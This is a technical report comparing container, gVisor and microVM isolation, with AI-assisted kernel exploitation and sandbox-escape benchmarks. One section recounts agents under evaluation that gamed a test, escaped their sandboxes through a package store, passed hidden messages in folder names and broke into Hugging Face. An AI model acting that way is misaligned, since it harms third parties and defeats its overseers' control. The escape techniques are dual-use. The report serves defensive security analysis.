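Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running customers' containers, already kept customers in separate virtual machines in 2021. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, escaped from their own container because Microsoft was still using a version of runc with the 2019 flaw. They reached only their own virtual machine, which Microsoft had designed to hold an attacker who got out of a container.

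But the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster that many customers shared. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a shared control program contacted that customer's machine and presented a token, which serves as a password. The token worked for running commands in every container in the cluster, including the one that managed the cluster. The researchers could collect the token on their own machine and use it to take over the cluster. They named the flaw Azurescape.

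In 2024, Wiz tested three AI platforms by signing up as a customer and running its own code. At Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets, it uploaded a model in a file format that can run code when a server loads it. The code obtained the server's credentials from the cloud metadata service and used them to read secrets in the cluster. Wiz also found that a customer's application could reach the internal store of container images and overwrite those belonging to others.

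Replicate runs AI models that customers package as containers. Wiz's container shared a network namespace with one of Replicate's own containers, which had an open connection to a queue of customers' requests. Replicate's container had already logged in, so Wiz could insert commands into the connection without a password. Wiz could have read or altered what other customers sent to their models.

SAP AI Core, the third platform, lets companies train models on their own data. SAP restricted each training job's network access, but the rules exempted one user account, and Wiz could run its job under that account. Wiz could then reach internal services that required no password, including file stores with customers' training data and a management service that gave Wiz control of the cluster.

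Wiz did not need a kernel flaw on any of these platforms. It reported its findings to the companies, which fixed them.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for another way to pass.

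Each agent ran in an isolated sandbox with no direct internet access, but all could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could download from the internet. In June, agents had exploited a flaw to become its administrators, and OpenAI rebuilt it after an outage on 4 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

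Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to one another. Agents could create folders in it, and they left messages for one another in the folders' names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the research organization Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked.

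The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. They also took over a testing application that a customer of Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset then caused a server that processes uploads to run the intruder's code. The intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI's report says agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process uploads, and went from the first one to administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

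The damage to customers was small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared connected to ExploitGym and a similar test.

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the attack into seven steps and notes that all of them use long-established techniques. The agents began with the network path they were allowed to use, then read credentials from a running program, got more from the metadata service, and eventually found a credential that gave access to everything. Three of the controls described above apply directly to those steps. OpenAI had the allowlist in place, but it included a vulnerable service with far more access than the sandboxes had.

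#### Whether a container escape took part

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, blames the incident on weak network and credential controls. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* also recommends narrower credentials, but it concludes that "Containers don't contain" and advises against running untrusted code on a shared kernel.

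OpenAI's early description left room for both readings. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had exploited the package proxy and then moved through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report, published on 26 August, gives a more precise sequence:

- **9 July, at OpenAI:** Two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls refused. It got out through Artifactory instead.
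- **11 July, at Hugging Face:** An agent in control of a processing worker used cluster credentials to enter a privileged workload, and from there gained root on the host.
- **19 July, at OpenAI:** Agents that had taken over Artifactory used a published Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to get out of its container and gain root on the host.

A container escape was therefore part of the Hugging Face breach, but it happened at Hugging Face and relied on credentials and a privileged workload. Willison (2026), summarizing Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), also says that the agent broke out of a container there. Agents got from OpenAI to the internet through the package store, and had already done so the day before the two gained root in their virtual machines. The kernel escape of 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and OpenAI states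 that the escape did not contribute to the intrusion.

iximiuz Labs is right that agents used a kernel flaw to escape a container, but that escape belongs to the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Credentials mattered there as well. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's conference talk that after gaining root, the agents obtained cloud credentials from the metadata service and exploited accounts with too many permissions. They ended up as administrators of the cluster.

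Modal said its isolation held. The agents had root inside one customer's container but, as far as the company could tell, did not compromise the platform beneath it.

OpenAI responded by strengthening both kinds of boundary. It removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and required microVMs for every job there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also promises tighter internet restrictions, and the technical report specifies two independent layers of network control for high-risk code, so that a breach of one leaves the other in place.

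There have been related incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and GitLab wrote in August that more developers of leading models were disclosing similar ones.

### A leak from a microVM that held

Another flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, could make the proxy itself leak the keys it protects. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that it affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0.

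Docker Sandboxes can run third-party "kits", packages that set up a particular coding agent. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which internet addresses could receive the developer's keys. *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that on later runs the proxy that adds keys to requests checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and not the address. If an update to the kit substituted an attacker's address, the proxy sent the real key there. The log recorded an ordinary permitted connection, with no mention of the key.

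The flaw affected 13 services. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic, and PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread attacks. The code never had to escape the microVM, which worked as intended throughout. The corrected version sends a key only to an address the developer approved for it.

Docker fixed a different identity flaw that September, within four hours of receiving a report. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes how an attacker could create an access token for Docker's public image store and have the store reassign it to another user without that user's consent. The attacker could then read or change the victim's images, depending on the token's permissions. Docker found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

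### How far the cases support the view

The table considers what a virtual machine around the attacker's container would have changed in each case, if the operator had changed nothing else.

| Case | What was shared | What failed | Would a virtual machine have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azurescape, 2021 | Kubernetes cluster and its control program | Outdated runc, then a token with too much power | No, each customer already had one |
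| Hugging Face, tested by Wiz, 2024 | Cluster and image store | Access to the metadata service and image store | No |
| Replicate, tested by Wiz, 2024 | Network namespace and request queue | Separation between customer and company networks | Only if it left Replicate's own container outside |
| SAP AI Core, tested by Wiz, 2024 | File stores and management service | Network rules and missing passwords | Not by itself |
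| OpenAI's sandboxes, 8–13 July 2026 | Package store | Flaws in the package store | No, and at least some sandboxes already had one |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Clusters and credentials | Dataset processing, then credentials with too much power | Probably not, since the credentials worked over the network |
| OpenAI's package store, 19 July 2026 | Host kernel | Kernel with a known flaw | Yes, at that step |
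| Docker Sandboxes, fixed November 2026 | Proxy that held the developer's keys | Check on where keys could go | No, the microVM held |

A virtual machine would clearly have blocked the attack, or one step of it, in only one of the eight rows. The cases are good evidence that operators lose more through networks and credentials than through the compute boundary, but they are a poor sample for measuring how much more.

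Azurescape and the three Wiz findings can't show whether the kernel would have withstood an attack, because they came from outsiders testing other companies' services. A researcher with an ordinary account can examine what that account's code can reach and usually stop before touching anyone's data. Trying a kernel exploit on a live shared server is riskier, because it may crash other customers' programs or expose their files, and a company's rules for researchers may forbid it. A tester who has already found an unprotected database also has no reason to attack the kernel.

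Evidence from unauthorized attacks avoids part of this bias, and some of it also supports securing networks and credentials first. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reports that intruders gained access to passwords and keys that Hugging Face members had stored for their applications. Security Magazine quotes Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig on an attack that AI ran from start to finish in less than an hour. The attack began with a vulnerable programming notebook and used stolen cloud credentials to find a login key, which led to a company database. But investigators may find attacks that use stolen keys more often, because these tend to leave records at the services where the keys are used, whereas the traces of an attack like Copy Fail can disappear when the server restarts.

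Supporters of stronger isolation also object that network and credential controls do nothing to stop an attacker from using a kernel flaw to reach a neighbouring sandbox. The Copy Fail attack on the payments service needed neither a network connection nor a key. A proxy that added the service's database password to its requests would have added it to the attacker's requests too, because they would have come from the same sandbox.

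What to secure first depends on what the sandboxed code needs. A coding agent that installs packages, uploads code and calls outside services has many routes out of the sandbox, so its operator should secure those routes before giving it a microVM. The shop owner's program needs only a spreadsheet and some Python libraries. Anthropic's code execution tool already runs such programs with no internet access, and a service can also withhold keys and internal connections. Hostile code would then have to attack mainly the boundary between the sandbox and the host.

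## How easily AI-assisted attackers can break the shared kernel

Kernel flaws that let code escape a container are not new, but until recently few people could exploit them. The view that hardened containers are good enough for most work depends partly on this, because a flaw in the shared kernel does little harm if nobody on the server knows how to use it. AI models are making these flaws easier to exploit. How much this increases the risk depends on what the models can do with flaws that are already public, whether they can find new ones, and how long servers stay unpatched.

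### SandboxEscapeBench

The most direct test is SandboxEscapeBench, the 18-task benchmark from Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each task puts a model in a container with a deliberate weakness and asks it to read a file on the host. Four tasks involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes. Eight involve the container's settings or its runtime, including the 2019 and 2024 runc flaws. The other six involve the kernel, including Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe.

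A virtual machine around the container acts as the host and holds the secret file. The model can run any command, usually as root in the container, and can reach the internet. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. Each model attempted each task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

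| Model | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 0.16 |

An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them. The large models reliably solved the six tasks at grades 1 and 2, which mostly involve misconfigurations. On the seven tasks at grade 3, which include both runc flaws, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts. No model solved any of the five tasks at grades 4 and 5.

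GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but its low score may not mean that it lacks the skill. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and almost half of its attempts included refusal language, often with requests for proof of authorization.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt at a grade 3 task had an independent 0.40 chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Five attempts would cost roughly $5, since many of the runs cost about a dollar. But 0.40 is an average over seven tasks, and if a model always solved some of them and never solved the others, repeating a failed attempt would not help.

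Another figure in the paper suggests that the truth is in between. Marchand and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of "samples", their word for attempts, which contradicts its overall rate of 49%. The 56% is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once, since 10 out of 18 is 56% and they compare it with another model's score on that measure. If so, and if Opus 4.5 solved all six easy tasks, it solved four of the seven at grade 3. Five tries would then have raised its success at that grade from 40% to 57%, well short of 92%.

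The models also succeeded more often with larger token budgets, which allowed longer attempts. Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Naming the flaw in advance roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks, but made little difference to GPT-5 except at small budgets. A real attacker can often get such a hint by looking up the host's kernel version in a public list of known flaws.

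#### Claude Mythos Preview

Newer models did much better on the benchmark within about two months of its publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The researchers gave the newer models 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

| Model | Failed attempts, out of 90 | Failures in which the model broke the sandbox |
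|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model damaged its own sandbox while trying an exploit and could no longer run useful commands. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash would draw attention to a real attack and end it. In 18 of the 75 crashes they detected among the newer models, the whole virtual machine that stood in for the host stopped responding, typically after a kernel exploit. On a real shared server, that would have stopped every tenant's programs.

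The benchmark's main limit is that the researchers planted flaws that were already public. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* confirms that every breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability. Two of the kernel tasks run versions of Linux from 2016, and the models may have seen exploits for these flaws in training. A patched and correctly configured server would have none of the 18 weaknesses. The results therefore apply to operators who make a mistake or fall behind with patches, and are poor evidence of whether a model can break a current kernel.

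Falling behind on kernel updates is riskier than the list of tasks suggests, because an old kernel usually has several flaws. In two of the four unintended escapes found during development, a model ignored the planted kernel flaw and exploited an easier one in the same version of Linux.

Mythos Preview has solved all the public tasks, so those tasks cannot measure how much better later models are. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests, but the published results cover no models later than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

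### From a published flaw to a working escape

Flaws that nobody planted provide more useful evidence. *Do containers still contain?* (Rory McCune, 2026) describes an experiment with CIFSwitch (CVE-2026-46243), a recently patched kernel flaw. The people who found it had published an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access to a machine. McCune, who specializes in container security, wasn't sure whether it could also get code out of a container and lacked the programming skill to find out.

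McCune gave Claude Opus 4.6 the published material, a single prompt and a way to test its work in disposable virtual machines, then left it to work unattended. The model produced a working container escape in two hours, at a cost of $13.

Other people had already found the flaw and worked out the basic attack. McCune also does not describe the container's settings, so a hardened container might have prevented the escape. But turning the basic attack into a container escape used to take a specialist's time, which kept many kernel flaws from being used this way. McCune now thinks nobody should rely on a container for isolation if an attacker may be able to run code inside it.

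About six weeks later, in the 19 July escape at OpenAI, agents did much the same thing on a real server, although nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI says the agents retrieved a public exploit for the kernel flaw and adapted it to that machine.

The flaw is in the kernel's handling of IPv6 network traffic, and the exploit needs certain namespace features (Smith, 2026, *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*). Red Hat's stopgap is to restrict user namespaces, so a container that could not create them may well have been safe. In August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to act. In *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, SecurityWeek said it knew of no other reports of the flaw's use.

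#### How often models succeed

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July, measured how often models could carry out attacks like this, using 193 real kernel flaws. For each flaw, the model received a description and a program that triggered it, then had two hours to break out of a restricted sandbox and gain control of the kernel. The researchers first switched off two standard defences, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. One defence loads the kernel at a random place in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to locate, and the other limits user namespaces.

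| Model | Kernel flaws exploited without the defences | Still exploited with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other models | 0 | 0 |

Even GPT-5.5 exploited only 4% of the flaws with the defences on. Two inexpensive measures stopped most of the attacks, which supports the case for hardening. But each model had one short attempt at each flaw, and some flaws may be impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks across the benchmark near the end.

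*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) gave its models more time but less help. It targeted Android phones, which use a version of the Linux kernel, and supplied only the public fix for each flaw. The model had to use the fix to work out how to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app, and then exploit it with the phone's usual defences on.

The models triggered 38 of the 152 flaws that had looked promising, and exploited 17. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the model's work and $321, and the typical one worked in 90% of repeated trials. On real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. The models mostly used established techniques, but Shehada and Qian found some that appeared to be new.

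These results do not transfer directly to servers, because an app and a container can reach different parts of the kernel. But Android confines apps with seccomp and SELinux, as an operator would confine a hardened container, and denies them many of the system calls that kernel exploits normally use. The study also found that the fix was enough to build an exploit for about one in nine of the candidates, so a flaw may not be safe just because nobody has published an exploit for it.

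#### What AI companies block

AI companies try to stop customers from doing this kind of work. Wang and colleagues ran their tests under special-access programmes with safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, every attempt by GPT-5.5 failed, usually before the model had run any commands.

Such filters probably deter casual attackers, but not every model has them. McCune chose Opus 4.6 because it performs security tasks that later Opus models tend to refuse. Shehada and Qian used only models that anyone can buy access to. An attacker needs only one capable model that will do the task, and new restrictions do not affect an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

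The strongest models of late 2026 are also more capable than those in the benchmarks. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber even broke out of a virtual machine that relied on outdated software.

### Flaws found with AI

Patching does not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and models can now find such flaws too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, reports that Theori's AI system found Copy Fail in about an hour from a single prompt.

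Cybernews describes a second case, CVE-2026-72018, which the security company XBOW found with an AI system. The system did most of the work, from deciding what to examine to developing the exploit. The flaw was in networking code for IBM mainframes. Few people had studied this code because it could not run on ordinary servers until kernel developers reorganized it. The flaw let an attacker gain root by writing 16 bytes in the wrong place, although human reviewers had thought such a small write would not matter.

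An attacker needs system-wide control of the network settings to use XBOW's flaw. A hardened container lacks that control, so dropping capabilities blocks the attack. But the same defense may not stop attacks that use other flaws. Much of the kernel is code that few people use or read, and it was safe partly because attackers didn't bother to read it either. With an AI system, they can examine it with little effort.

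Kernels other than Linux are affected too. *MAD Bugs* (2026), by the security company Calif, describes how Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Calif then asked Claude to exploit the flaw, and it produced two working attacks after about four hours of work. These were more serious than a typical container escape because the attacker could launch them from another machine.

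### How many kernel flaws there are

In the spring of 2026, serious kernel flaws became public faster than many operators could respond. Dirty Frag became public eight days after Copy Fail. According to the security company Averlon, patches were not ready because someone had broken the agreement to keep the flaw secret until they could be released. Fragnesia followed, and exploit code for DirtyDecrypt came out on 19 May. Red Hat describes the three later flaws as variations on the page-cache mistake behind Copy Fail.

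The Hacker News' *Container Security* reports that the company behind the DirtyDecrypt exploit found the flaw on its own, then learned that the kernel's maintainers had already fixed it. If two groups can find the same flaw independently, an attacker may find it too.

| Flaw | Details published | What an attacker needs | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | April | Permission to create a user namespace | Root and a container escape |
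| GhostLock | July | Ordinary calls that many programs make | Root in 97% of tests, and a container escape |
| RefluXFS | July | A host that uses the XFS file system, among other conditions | Root from an ordinary account |
| SCTPhantom | August | Access to SCTP, an uncommon network protocol | Root on the host from a container |
| CVE-2026-80521 | September | Access to the sockets that local programs use to communicate | Root on the host from a container |

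Hardening would help more against some of these bugs than others. An operator can easily forbid user namespaces or block SCTP. GhostLock is harder to block because it uses calls that are part of normal threading, which lets a program do several things at once. The code containing GhostLock had been in nearly every major version of Linux since 2011, and SCTPhantom dates from 2008.

Cybernews quotes a much larger number from depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security tools. Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published between the start of 2026 and late September, or more than 20 a day, and concluded that containers are no longer a safe security boundary.

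The number of kernel CVEs greatly overstates the number of ways out of a container. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have issued CVE numbers themselves, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security, without first checking whether anyone could exploit the fault. NanoVMs (2025), which sells an alternative to containers, links the surge in CVEs to this change. Many of the faults are in drivers for hardware that a cloud server doesn't have. Others can only crash the machine, or need privileges that a container lacks. Shehada and Qian examined 33 months of kernel CVEs, discarded those that an app could not reach or use, and managed to trigger just 38 of the rest.

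Narrower lists give a better idea of the danger. The gVisor project keeps a list of high-impact kernel flaws, based mainly on the security bulletins for Google's Kubernetes service. It had 25 entries for 2026 by early August, compared with 28 for all of 2025 and 20 for 2024. The project uses the list to advertise how many of these flaws gVisor stops, so it has little reason to leave any out. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used contains a little over two dozen for the Linux kernel across all years, according to SecurityWeek. That is a minimum, because attacks like Copy Fail can leave little trace.

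Serious flaws therefore number in the dozens a year, not the thousands, but the rate is rising. For a service with hostile tenants, 25 in seven months is already a lot. That is about one every nine days, and each may require the operator to install a new kernel and restart every host.

### The wait for a patch

Servers can remain exposed for weeks after the kernel is fixed. CVE-2026-80521 is a flaw in how the kernel cleans up the sockets that programs on one machine use to communicate. Kernel developers fixed it on 6 August 2026. On 22 September, 47 days later, depthfirst published an exploit that escapes from a container on Ubuntu 26.04. The Hacker News reported the next day that Ubuntu had still not shipped the fix for that version or two older ones, including kernels made for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Servers running those versions were therefore exposed even with every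 available update installed. Blocking the sockets, as operators blocked AF_ALG after Copy Fail, is not a practical stopgap because too many programs use them.

According to The Hacker News, there were no known confirmed attacks using this flaw. But the fix had been public since August, and attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. An attacker who started work the day the fix became public, and took the 14.3 hours typical in Shehada and Qian's study, would have had a working exploit by 7 August, more than six weeks before depthfirst published one. The attacker would first have had to notice the fix among the more than 200 changes developers make to the kernel on an average day, and a security fix may look like any other change. Reading them all is tedious for a person, but an attacker could have a model do it at only moderate expense.

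Before models could write exploits, operators often had more time to patch. For example, developers fixed CVE-2026-23111 in February, the first public exploit appeared in April, and a full technical account followed in June. An operator who patched within a month was ahead of the published attacks. Patching within a month is too slow when an exploit takes a day or less to write.

Fixes take even longer to reach phones: a median of 181 days on Pixel devices for the flaws that Shehada and Qian's models exploited. Cloud operators can usually patch faster because they control their machines and do not have to wait for a phone manufacturer. Still, OpenAI's agents found a host with a publicly known kernel flaw, even though the company is well funded and has its own security team.

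It can also be hard to tell whether a server is safe. Linux distributions often add a fix to an older kernel instead of moving customers to a new version. Field Effect, a security company, points out that an older kernel may therefore be fully patched while a newer one is still vulnerable, so operators have to check the distributor's notices. A new kernel also takes effect only when the machine restarts. Restarting interrupts whatever the tenants are running, so operators are tempted to delay it.

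### Whether AI helps defenders as much

AI can help defenders with the same tasks. Theori and XBOW reported the flaws they found, and kernel developers fixed both. Once every server has the fix for a flaw, nobody can use it again, so a long search by well-meaning researchers could make the kernel safer. However, developers keep adding and reorganizing kernel code, and one reorganization exposed the flaw XBOW found on ordinary servers.

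Models can also help people decide which fixes to install first. Only 3 of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's models exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, which suggests that the people responsible for phones had not recognized that the rest were dangerous. Shehada and Qian propose that maintainers use the same method to quickly identify the fixes that matter. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about ranking flaws by severity.

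After the next kernel flaw becomes public, an operator could also have a model try to exploit it from inside a copy of the operator's own hardened container. If McCune's experiment is typical, the test would take an afternoon and cost less than a meal. An escape would show that the operator needs to act at once, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because another model, or the same one with more time, might succeed.

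The slowest part of fixing a kernel bug is getting the finished fix onto servers. Distributors have to adapt and test each fix, and operators have to schedule restarts. AI can speed up some of the testing, but so far attackers have gained more from AI than defenders have, because they can use an exploit as soon as it works.

How long servers stay exposed depends on the operator. A large cloud provider that builds its own kernels and can move tenants off a machine before restarting it may patch a kernel flaw within days. A small company that waits for its distribution's updates may be exposed for weeks, several times a year.

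Depthfirst's conclusion is close to right for services that let strangers open an account and run any code, although its count is misleading. Such a service should assume that at some point a tenant will have a working exploit for the kernel it is running.

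## How well gVisor and virtual machines have held

A service that must assume some tenant can break the shared kernel needs to know how much harder gVisor and virtual machines are to break. This became harder to judge between June and October 2026, when researchers published four flaws that let code in a Linux virtual machine attack the host. They found one with the help of an AI model.

### The comparison of five products

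Andronchik and Lokhmakov finished their study on 24 May, just before the first of these escapes. Besides measuring system calls and filters, they ran 28 checks for host details that a program could read from inside each sandbox. For the software underneath each product, they counted the flaws published over two years and looked for public evidence of fuzzing, which is automated testing with random or malformed input. They also worked out how old each product's copy of that software was.

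| Product | Host details exposed | CVEs in two years | CVEs that could lead to an escape | Public fuzzing | Age of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker) | 0 | 2 | 2 | None | Unchanged for 399 days in the version customers install |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Updated every one to three months |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 tests, compiled but not run | Unchanged for 471 days |
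| gVisor | 2 | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results | Current |
| Daytona (runc) | 10 | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests | Current |

The exposed details help an attacker prepare. Besides the kernel version, Daytona revealed the host's processor model and the serial numbers of its disks. Two tenants who read the same serial number know they share a server. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and model name because its developers had not written substitutes for the two files that contain them. Arrakis exposed the processor's name through a setting that an operator can change.

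Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank libkrun by its CVE count, which is zero, because they found no public fuzzing or published security study of it. It may have no known flaws because nobody has looked for them. They also found no fuzzer in Firecracker's public code, but they think AWS probably runs its own privately.

gVisor's record rests on more searching. Its only published escape dates from 2018, when a gap in its filter let code rename files on the host. Two of its three recent CVEs came from weak random numbers in its networking code, which could reveal details such as a sandbox's local address. gVisor's developers usually release a fix long before they announce the flaw, by between 165 and 458 days for the last four. This is good for operators who install updates, but it also means that a flaw which fuzzing catches early may never receive a CVE number.

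Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzz tests, including one for its simulated disk, but the project's automatic checks only confirm that this test compiles, without running it. In May 2026, the project disclosed a memory error in the disk code, CVE-2026-45782, that could let a guest run code on the host. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, had found it in a manual audit.

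gVisor was the only product that fully met the study's standard for resistance to escapes. Programs inside it could reach 5 of 14 kernel features that past exploits had used, compared with 7 to 12 in the other products. The microVMs' numbers are not directly comparable, because some of those features belong to the guest's own kernel. The study did not try any exploits, and it left out attacks between tenants, which are the main concern on a shared service.

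#### What a small attack surface proves

A small attack surface limits the code an attacker can reach, but it doesn't show how many mistakes that code contains. Firecracker had the strictest filter that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read, but both of its 2026 flaws still put the host at risk.

One of them, CVE-2026-1386, was in the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes as a second line of defence. It could let an attacker use a symbolic link to overwrite files on the host. The other was in optional code that connects simulated devices to the guest. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with root in the guest could use it to crash Firecracker, or possibly to run code on the host if further conditions held, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS (2026) notes that the code is off by default, and thanks Anthropic for reporting the flaw.

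The number of system calls is also a poor measure of how exposed two important parts of the host are. A guest can reach KVM without the monitor making any system call, because the processor passes control directly from the guest to KVM. And a single permitted call, such as the one that sends a network packet, can carry data that triggers a bug deep in the host's kernel. Both kinds of attack succeeded later in the year.

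A well-designed sandbox can still be vulnerable if its software is out of date. Arrakis kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers released 12 newer ones. Arrakis therefore lacked the fixes for the disk flaw and for an earlier flaw that could expose the host's files. The Firecracker version that E2B supplied to self-hosting customers was in the range affected by CVE-2026-5747. A sandbox would have been at risk only if the optional device code was turned on, and the comparison does not establish whether it was. E2B's hosted service may use a newer version, but outsiders cannot check. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but had every recent runc fix.

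### Three escapes through KVM

Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported three flaws in KVM that let a guest run commands on the host with full control.

| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Part of KVM at fault | What the attacker needs | In Linux since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | June | Simulated interrupt controller for Arm processors | Root in the guest | 2024 |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | July | Older memory-translation code for Intel and AMD processors | Root in the guest and nested virtualization | 2010 |
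| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | August | The same memory-translation code | Root in the guest and nested virtualization, plus a particular memory set-up on Intel | 2020 |

An interrupt is a signal that a device sends when it needs the processor to respond. On Arm servers, KVM simulates the hardware that routes interrupts to a guest, and ITScape is a timing error in that simulation. If several operations ran at once, KVM could free the same memory more than once and then keep using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists the main effect as instability or a crash.

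That description is probably too mild. Kim's *ITScape* documents a demonstration that ran code in the host's kernel. It used an emulated server and a test program that set up the guest from the host's side, so it would not work unchanged against a cloud service. Kim says a version for real attacks exists but will not be released.

Januscape and Zapscape depend on nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. The processor normally translates a guest's memory addresses into the host's. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that nesting makes KVM fall back on older code, which does part of this translation in software. Most guests never use that code, so few people reviewed it.

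Zapscape comes from a check that KVM made too early. KVM confirmed that a memory record was still valid, then freed some memory, which could invalidate that record, and continued without checking again (The Hacker News, 2026). The fix moves the check to after the memory is freed. On Intel processors, but not on AMD ones, the attack also requires the host to offer the guest two particular formats for its memory tables.

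Turning off nested virtualization blocks both attacks, and a service that adds up sales figures has no use for it. But in May, before either flaw was public, Andronchik and Lokhmakov reported that Arrakis gave sandboxed programs working access to nested KVM by default. The default sandbox also ran programs as root, so on a host with an unpatched kernel it would have met both conditions listed in the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

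Requiring root in the guest does little to stop attackers who rent a virtual machine, because they normally have root in it. Where a sandbox runs code as an ordinary user, an attacker could first use a flaw such as Dirty Frag to take over the guest, according to Kim's *Zapscape*. Guest kernels are therefore worth patching, even though the design assumes that attackers will sometimes control them.

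All three faults are in KVM, so choosing a different monitor would not have helped. Wilhelm (2021), then at Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that KVM was worth searching for flaws because one exploit might work against several large cloud companies. These companies probably write or heavily modify their own monitors, Wilhelm reasoned, but have less reason to change KVM. Wilhelm had already found flaws in KVM's nested virtualization for Intel processors and went on to examine the AMD version. Specialists therefore knew five years before Januscape that this was a promising place to look.

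gVisor comes out of this episode better than microVMs do. In its default mode it doesn't use KVM, so none of the three flaws gave a gVisor tenant a direct way to the host.

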